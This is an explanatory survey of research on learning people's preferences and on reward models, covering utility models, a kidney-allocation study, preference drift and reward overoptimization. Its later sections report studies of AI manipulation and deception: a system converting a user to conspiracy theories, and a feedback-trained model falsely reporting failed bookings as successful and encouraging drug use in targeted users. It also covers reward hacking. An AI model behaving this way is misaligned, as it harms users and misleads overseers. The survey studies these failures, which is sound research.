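*Learning GAI-Decomposable Utility Models for Multiattribute Decision Making* (Herin, Perny and Sokolovska, 2024) gives the example of a buyer who wants a Ferrari to be red but a Porsche to be blue. An additive function can't represent both preferences, because it gives each colour the same score whatever the car. If we fitted one anyway, it might score the two colours about equally, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the buyer doesn't care about colour.

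A table with a utility for every combination could represent any preference, but ten attributes with three values each would need 59,049 entries. Herin and colleagues' middle course is to add up small tables for groups of attributes that interact. If the buyer also wants black seats in a red car and white seats in a blue one, the function is

utility = score(make, body colour) + score(body colour, seat colour)

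The analyst doesn't need to know the groups of attributes in advance. The method starts with every possible group (1,023 for ten attributes) and penalises the total weight on groups, so that most get zero weight.

The tables can still mislead a reader. Adding 1 to every red entry in one table and subtracting 1 from every red entry in the other leaves every car's utility unchanged, but makes the buyer look keener on red in the first table. Herin and colleagues avoid this by putting the general appeal of each colour in a separate table and requiring every table to average zero over each of its attributes.

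They tested the method on six datasets, four of which contain people's judgements or ratings. The table shows the average error on new cases:

| What the data rate | Linear | Additive, with curves | Sparse interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecturers | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.124 |
| Job candidates, by one decision-maker | 0.243 | 0.201 | 0.047 |
| Job candidates, by psychological evaluation | 0.082 | 0.083 | 0.084 |
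| Cities | 0.063 | 0.049 | 0.051 |

Interactions mattered a great deal in the first two datasets and not at all in the others.

Even when attributes don't interact, giving each one a single weight can mislead. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that assuming preferences are linear when they are not can distort both the ranking of options and the apparent importance of each criterion. Its alternative method assumes only that a better score on a criterion never makes an option worse, and is guaranteed to do as well as linear regression, up to a constant factor. But the paper leaves open how to explain the curves this method produces to people without technical training.

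### Who should get the kidney?

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, wanted a model that simplifies decisions the way people do. They used data from two studies, with 15 and 40 participants. Over ten days, participants repeatedly chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the smaller study, patients differed in their number of dependents, the years of life they would gain, how much they drank and how many crimes they had committed. Participants made more than 300 usable choices each, on average, and the researchers fitted a separate model to each person.

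The model has two steps. A learned rule first turns each feature of a patient into a score. A fixed rule then adds up each patient's scores and compares the totals:

P(A gets the kidney) = σ(total score of A − total score of B)

Suppose someone cares only whether a patient has any dependents. The learned rule might give 0 points for no dependents and 1 point for one or two. The straight line closest to these scores rises by 0.5 per dependent, so a linear model would give the second dependent as much weight as the first. A rule can also depend on one other feature.

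Cousins and colleagues derived this form from assumptions about choice. These include that the order in which the patients appear makes no difference, and that the probability of choosing A over C follows from the probabilities for A over B and B over C. A further assumption is that the effect of changing two features follows from the effects of changing each one alone. Given a technical condition, these assumptions imply that the features have scores that can be added together. If the scores are linear and choices follow the logit rule, the result is ordinary logistic regression.

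In the model for a participant called P4, dependents and drinking mattered most and crimes hardly mattered. Having one dependent instead of none made a much bigger difference than having two instead of one. Years of life gained counted only for patients without dependents.

The table shows how often each kind of model predicted choices that the researchers had held back:

| Model | 15 participants | 40 participants |
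|---|---|---|
| Two-step model | 90% | 90% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% |
| Drift-diffusion model (also uses reaction times) | 89% | 88% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% |
| Random forest (combines many decision trees) | 86% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% |

The two-step model was at least as accurate as every alternative, but its lead over logistic regression was negligible.

### Inspecting a reward model

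A neural reward model has no list of weights that people can read, so researchers have to test it from outside. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) made saliency maps, which show how strongly the reward responds to each part of an image. They trained one network on a simple game in which an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square. The map suggested that the network was not using the image from before the move, which it needed to determine where the goal had been. Since the agent covers the goal on reaching it, the researchers guessed that the network gave 1 point whenever no goal was visible. They tested this with artificial images, and the reward was close to 1 when they deleted the goal and close to 0 when the agent covered one goal but a second was still visible.

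In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward depended mostly on the score display. Saliency maps can't show whether such a flaw matters. Agents trained on the faulty goal reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a version with two goals. But Michaud and colleagues point out that the same reward would fail badly if the game contained an object that deleted the goals, because the agent would go straight to it.

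*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compares how ten open reward models for text score every possible one-token answer (usually a word or part of one) to questions about values. Scores differed greatly between models trained for similar purposes. They also changed with the framing of the question, favoured common words, and showed biases against some identity groups. It is unclear how far results from one-token answers apply to ordinary conversations.

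Other researchers describe the training data instead. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis and colleagues, 2025) compresses a set of comparisons into a short list of written principles. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues trained a network to describe the difference between two answers using about four of 32 features. A language model then put each feature into words, and a regression estimated how it affected an answer's chance of being chosen, holding length constant. They found conflicting preferences across seven datasets. For example, jokes helped an answer on Reddit but hurt it in a dataset Anthropic collected to train assistants. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and voters often chose toxic answers instead.

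An explanation of a reward model's scores can sound right and still be wrong. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations by editing answers. If a reward model supposedly gives higher scores to answers with concrete examples, adding one to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing one from the higher-scoring answer should lower its score. GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests only 35–38% of the time. Explanations from smaller language models trained on the results of such tests passed 38–48% of the time.

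### Do readable models predict worse?

Readable models don't have to be less accurate. In the kidney study, the two-step model matched or beat the neural network, and in the heart-transplant study, linear functions predicted people's answers better than language models did. However, the decision tree, which is also readable, had the lowest accuracy in the table. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) also says that readable forms such as trees can reduce performance, and instead explains a reward after it has been learned.

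Readable models lose more predictive accuracy when the options are pieces of text. Movva and colleagues' features achieved 67% of a neural reward model's improvement over guessing, which is a lot for about four features per comparison, but the missing third is substantial. The loss is greater than for patients described by four numbers because two chatbot answers can differ in countless ways, which gives a neural network more to find.

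When there is little data, restricting a model to readable features can even improve its predictions. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model list reasons for choosing each of many options and condense them into ten named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. They then estimated each person's preferences from 20 choices. Estimates based on these dimensions predicted held-out choices 7 to 8 percentage points better than estimates based on ten random dimensions, and at least as well as those based on the ten unnamed dimensions that capture the most variation between options.

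### Does a readable model show how someone decides?

Three readable models of P4 give different explanations of P4's choices. Logistic regression (76% accurate) gives each feature a fixed weight, with no thresholds. The decision tree (70%) shows that years of life matter only for patients without dependents, but it doesn't show that crimes hardly matter. The two-step model (78%) shows both of these patterns, along with several thresholds. Its lead over logistic regression is smaller than the variation between repeated tests, so accuracy gives little reason to believe one model's explanation over the other's.

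Cousins and colleagues also simulated five decision-makers with known rules. One gave a point to patients who had waited more than six years. The two-step model recovered that threshold, which logistic regression and the decision tree did not reveal. But the researchers had designed the two-step model to find rules of this kind. They acknowledge that their assumptions describe an idealised decision-maker and that they haven't yet tested whether people understand the models.

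People's own explanations provide another check, though people often describe their reasons badly. Movva and colleagues compared their features with reasons that annotators had written. At least one of the four active features matched the reason in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

A weight can also mislead readers about a person's values even when it describes the data correctly. In one dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators called themselves centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues attribute this to sustainability being irrelevant to the questions. Someone who read only the weight could conclude that the annotators disliked environmentalism.

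### When people can predict an algorithm

*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether people could predict an algorithm's rankings without being told how it works. Each of 1,250 people saw a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. After some practice with feedback, they predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

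The researchers expected people to predict an algorithm successfully only if it met three conditions. Its underlying concept must come readily to mind (available), form a single idea (compact), and mean the same to the person as to the algorithm (aligned). People were right 85% of the time for the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time for the rest, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy was at least 80% for each of the five and at most 62% for any of the others.

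Technical complexity mattered much less. Neural networks that ranked posts by toxicity or writing quality were among the five predictable algorithms. Counting first-person pronouns is trivial for a computer, but people predicted that algorithm poorly, and few of them thought of it.

Participants sometimes predicted well without understanding the algorithm. One put shorter posts first and was right 87% of the time, though the algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. This shortcut would stop working if long posts became popular.

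The pairs contrasted posts from near the top and bottom of the ranking, which made the task easier, and none of the algorithms was personalised. Popowski and colleagues suggest that people might find a personalised feed predictable because "it picks what I like" is a simple idea. But a commuter who predicts an estimate by asking what they would like won't foresee its mistakes that way, because their prediction will be right only where the estimate is right. Popowski and colleagues accept that spotting errors often requires knowing how an algorithm works.

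### Correcting a wrong weight

Suppose an estimate gives the commuter a weight of 0.1 for each minute, 0.5 for each dollar and 0.5 for having to stand. An hour is then worth $12 and a seat $1. The commuter objects that an hour is worth $20 to them. Lowering the dollar weight to 0.3 makes an hour worth $20 but raises the value of a seat to $1.67. Raising the minute weight to 0.167 also makes an hour worth $20 and keeps the seat at $1, but a seat is then worth three minutes instead of five. The commuter therefore needs to check the other trade-offs too, or the analyst can hold the value of an hour at $20 and refit the remaining weights to the choices.

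Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas tested a softer version of this, in which the estimator balances people's corrections against their choices. After each choice, the software displayed three conclusions it had drawn, such as that the person loves suspense. Some people could keep or delete each conclusion, and others could change its strength. The table shows the effect on accuracy for held-out choices, in percentage points:

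| What people could do | Moral dilemmas (297 people) | Films (297 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or delete conclusions | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Change their strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The corrections helped most when the estimator had seen only a few choices. In all four groups, people preferred the summary of their tastes that included their corrections, even where the corrections hadn't improved the predictions. Someone's approval of an estimate is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate.

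A neural reward model has no single weight to change, so developers correct its training data. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena votes in which people had preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. A reward model trained on the corrected votes chose the right answer in 46% of safety tests, up from 9% without the corrections. Guessing would score 25%. The model's other abilities didn't suffer. A study by He and colleagues instead took the worse answers, added superficial features that raised their scores, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better answers. This made the model harder to fool and largely preserved its general performance.

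Reversing the votes made the reward model safer, but it also overrode what the voters had chosen. Whether to override people's choices is also a question when an estimate correctly describes a habit the person wants to drop. In the 2025 preprint of the kidney study, Cousins and colleagues suggest replacing a biased rule in the model with one the person specifies. If P4 decided that drinking shouldn't count, an analyst could set all the scores for drinking to zero. The model would then predict P4's past choices less well, so the correction would look like a mistake in a test on those choices.

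## Does an estimate hold over time and under heavy use?

P4, the participant in the kidney study, may choose a different patient next week without having decided to change any values. A reliable estimate has to hold up when choices vary like this, when the analyst picks the wrong formula or has little data, and when an assistant acts on the estimate repeatedly.

### Asking the same question again

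Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often people repeat their answers. Participants completed up to five sessions within two weeks, and in each session they decided 60 times which of two patients should get a kidney. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

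On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when one patient was better on seven of the eight features, and less consistent when the advantages were evenly split between the two patients.

As we saw with completeness, inconsistent answers limit how accurate any estimate can be, and they can also be hard to interpret. If someone chooses patient A over patient B 80% of the time, the logit rule implies that A is better by about 1.4 units. But someone who chose A throughout the first four sessions and B throughout the fifth would also have chosen A 80% of the time, and they may have changed their mind. An estimator that ignores dates would give both people the same estimate.

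The right estimator depends on why a person's answers vary. If the variation is noise, the analyst should use all the answers so that the errors average out. If the person has reconsidered, the latest answers should count most. If they got tired, the earliest answers should count most. If they are still working out what they think, the analyst should keep asking.

Time helps to separate noise from change. Steady noise makes two answers disagree as often after a minute as after a week, whereas a real change makes disagreement grow. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions. Agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew, but only slightly (a rank correlation of −0.12). They then split the participants at the median on both measures, the steadiness of their answers and the similarity of their models:

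| Answers | Models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Similar | 147 | Began with few features and came to rely on even fewer |
| Steady | Different | 49 | Began with more features, then simplified |
| Unsteady | Similar | 55 | Kept using many features |
| Unsteady | Different | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their weights |

A neural network trained on one person's answers made errors 16 percentage points more often for the last group than for the first. For the last group, models trained on one session also got worse as time passed, in three tests out of four. This is better evidence of real change than the differences between models are. Sixty noisy answers about eight features can produce quite different weights in two sessions even if the person's values never move, but steady noise would not make a model less accurate every week. (Growing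 fatigue might.)

Even when preferences have really changed, the analyst doesn't know from the change alone which ones to follow. The people who simplified may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been saving effort. Keswani and colleagues conclude that an analyst can't tell which from choices alone, and suggest also asking people for their reasons.

### Wrong formulas and small samples

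An estimate can also depend on the kind of formula the analyst assumes. If a guest judges hotels by their worst feature, a hotel with five stars for location and one for cleanliness gets one star overall. A formula that averages the two ratings predicts three, and collecting more reviews won't correct the error.

The method in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, by Madeline Kitch and Nihar Shah, lets the data decide how far to trust a linear formula. It takes people's ratings of separate criteria along with their overall ratings, and looks for the function that minimises

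average squared error + λ × average squared distance from the nearest linear function

The function must also never give a lower overall rating when one criterion improves. Any function that obeys this rule is allowed when λ is zero, but only linear ones are allowed when λ is infinite. The method fits a function to three-quarters of the data for each λ in a range, keeps the value whose function best predicts the remaining quarter, and uses that value to refit on all the data.

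The earlier guarantee, that the method does as well as linear regression up to a constant factor, applies to people whose preferences are linear. If the true function has any other shape that obeys the rule, the method's error still shrinks towards zero, provided every combination of ratings has some chance of appearing. But it may shrink slowly. Halving the guaranteed bound on the error takes roughly four times as many ratings with two criteria, and 64 times as many with six.

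In simulations with two criteria, the method matched linear regression when preferences were linear, even with 50 ratings. For simulated people who judged by the worst feature, linear regression's error was 1.2 times the method's with 50 ratings and more than 13 times with 1,000. The choice of formula made little difference with 50 ratings because neither method could learn much from so few, but it made a large difference by 1,000, when linear regression had stopped improving.

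Kitch and Shah also used hundreds of thousands of hotel ratings from Tripadvisor. Their method reduced the prediction error by only 8 to 12%, because most of the error came from guests who gave the same ratings for individual aspects, such as service, but different overall ratings. It removed 54 to 69% of the error that a better function could have removed. Someone who only wants to predict ratings could therefore keep the linear formula, but it gives a poorer picture of what guests value. It misses, for example, that going from one star to two for service raised the overall rating a lot, while going from four to five hardly changed it.

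To use the method, the analyst still has to know which direction is better. That is a safe assumption for cleanliness but not for something like room temperature.

### When acting on an estimate changes the person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a system that can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob doesn't want them, and the first one lowers his utility by 100 units. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and after that each one raises his utility by 100. If the system adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment, the total returns to zero after the second theory and is positive from the third onwards, so a system that plans that far ahead will convert him. Bob's later choices will then fit the estimate perfectly, so testing the estimate against them would not reveal a problem.

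The system may understand Bob very well both before and after. The difficulty is deciding which Bob's preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers:

| What the system should maximise | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, judged by the person's preferences at that moment | It pays to make the person easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction judged by their final preferences | The same, and their earlier objections no longer count at all |
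| Satisfaction judged by their initial preferences | The person can't change their mind, and may end up miserable |
| Satisfaction judged by the preferences they would have had without the system | The system can't help them improve their preferences, and may still influence them |
| Satisfaction at each moment, without altering how their preferences develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
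| Satisfaction at the next moment only | Clickbait |
| Satisfaction judged by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still push the person away from that set |
| An outcome at least as good as doing nothing, by every set of preferences the person could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only option |

A system that uses a person's initial preferences gains nothing by changing them, but this isn't always safe. In Carroll and colleagues' counterexample, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial preferences would talk him into becoming a poet and keep him in that life.

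Planning less far ahead doesn't solve the problem either. It rules out slow manipulation, but a system that looks only one step ahead is rewarded for serving clickbait, because it counts the immediate click and ignores the user's later loss of trust. A system that plans further ahead would take that loss into account, but it could also gain from converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the system knows all of the person's possible preferences and how they would change, so better estimation would not remove the dilemma.

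*Constructive Alignment* objects that following the last rule in the table would often mean doing nothing. It treats influence as unavoidable and proposes limits on it, including a cap on how far a system may shift someone's preferences and a test of whether the person, looking back at the end, endorses what happened. Bob's conversion would pass the second test, because the converted Bob approves of it. Preventing such a conversion would therefore depend mostly on the cap, and somebody has to decide where to set it.

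Language models can learn this kind of influence from feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. It learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, and to encourage drug use in people who wanted encouragement. When only 2% of users would reward such advice, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and behaved normally with nearly everyone else. This would barely change an average satisfaction score. Adding safety training made little difference. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes the trained model became manipulative in subtler ways.

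Those users were simulated, and the evidence from real people is mixed. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gave some participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted. After eight weeks their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. The main obstacle was that the subject often didn't come up, and 40% of the people with the covert chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. However, this chatbot was following an instruction and had not been trained on what worked, as Williams and colleagues' model had.

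Preferences about AI itself may be easier to shift, because people experience AI directly every time they use it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, followed 981 people who talked to an AI for five minutes a day over 28 days. Their preferences for discussing personal matters shifted from other people towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. Perhaps they had simply learned that the AI was more helpful than they expected.

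Trials with 3,534 people by Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, suggest a less comfortable explanation. Over four weeks with an AI designed to seek a relationship, people's desire to continue diverged from their enjoyment of it, and the researchers found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. This is again the gap between decision utility and experienced utility. An estimator that relied on how often people came back would measure only decision utility.

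### When choosing the best option selects for errors

Heavy use causes problems even if the person never changes. Suppose ten routes to work are equally good, and the estimated value of each has a random error with a standard deviation of $1. The estimates are right on average, but an assistant that books the route with the highest estimate is choosing the largest overestimate, which averages $1.54. With 100 routes, it averages $2.51. Each booking therefore has a predicted gain that the commuter doesn't get.

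That does no harm when the routes are equally good, but it does when some estimates are less certain than others. Suppose the assistant knows the usual train well, and that train is $1 better than every unfamiliar route. The errors for the unfamiliar routes still have a standard deviation of $1. The assistant wrongly books an unfamiliar route 16% of the time when it considers one, 82% when it considers ten and 97% when it considers 20, so searching more widely makes its bookings worse.

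Reward models have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons people made, but training a chatbot against it will favour answers whose scores are much too high. This produces some answers that are repetitive, wordy or exaggerated in style.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect by letting a fixed reward model stand in for people, so that the researchers knew the "true" score of every answer. They trained other reward models on its judgements and optimised against those. The true score rose at first and then levelled off or fell. For reinforcement learning, the gain followed the formula

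gain = d × (a − b × log d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chatbot's new behaviour and its original behaviour, and a and b depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the gain peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7, and has vanished by the time d reaches 7.4. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, so leaving out the reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

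The 2022 work did not produce a clear rule for how the amount of data matters. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. If the true scores of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, then

gain ≤ s × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

K is the divergence from the original behaviour, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Picking the best of ten answers gives a K of 1.40, which limits the gain to 1.67s. A perfect judge would achieve 1.54s, so the limit is fairly tight. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 40%.

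To test this, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the source of true scores and trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The largest achievable gain in true score grew in line with the square root of log M, even when noise had reversed a third of the comparisons. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted about as well. The practical advice is to let a chatbot's distance from its original behaviour grow no faster than the logarithm of the amount of data. Because the true scores came from a model, the experiment doesn't test the effect of errors that human judges share.

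### Caution and new questions

If the assistant keeps a distribution for each route instead of a single estimate, it can allow for its uncertainty. Suppose it subtracts two standard deviations, or $2, from its estimate for each unfamiliar route. With ten such routes, wrong bookings fall from 82% to about 1%. But if one of those routes were really $1.50 better than the train, the assistant, with the same subtraction, would book it only about 31% of the time.

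Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give a general formula for turning a distribution of scores into one cautious score:

cautious score = −t × log(average of exp(−score ÷ t))

Suppose an answer's score is equally likely to be 0 or 4. With t at 10, its cautious score is 1.80, close to the average of 2. With t at 1 it is 0.68, and as t approaches zero it approaches the worst case, 0. An answer certain to score 1.5 would therefore rank below this one when t is 10 and above it when t is 1. Several older rules, such as averaging the scores of several reward models or taking the lowest, are special cases of the cautious score.

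The formula is only as accurate as the distribution of errors it uses. Developers usually estimate that distribution with an ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately, and treat disagreement between the members as uncertainty. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites experiments from 2022 in which Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found that this uncertainty was only weakly related to the actual errors. They attributed this partly to the members all starting from the same language model, so that they tended to be wrong together. If the assistant booking routes used a standard deviation of 20 cents for its errors when the true figure was $1, it would subtract 40 cents instead of $2 and would still make the wrong booking 57% of the time.

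Developers often train a model first on a fixed set of data, keeping it close to its original behaviour, and then on answers it generates itself. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping the model closer to its original behaviour in the first stage can make it exploit the reward model's errors more in the second.

The other remedy is to ask again. The assistant could have the commuter try the top-scoring route, and switch to it only if a fresh estimate also puts it above the train. The error in the fresh estimate is independent of the error that put the route on top, so wrong switches fall from 82% to about 13%. Gleave and Irving found that choosing questions by the ensemble's uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random, but asking about the option the search has just picked doesn't require that uncertainty to track the ensemble's errors.

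Asking people again corrects only errors that vary between answers. People who unintentionally favour confident answers will do so the second time too. If the system has already influenced the person, asking again can make matters worse. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob has been converted to conspiracy theories and would ask for more of them. Keeping his old answers would at least show that he had changed, but not whether the system should follow his earlier preferences or his current ones.
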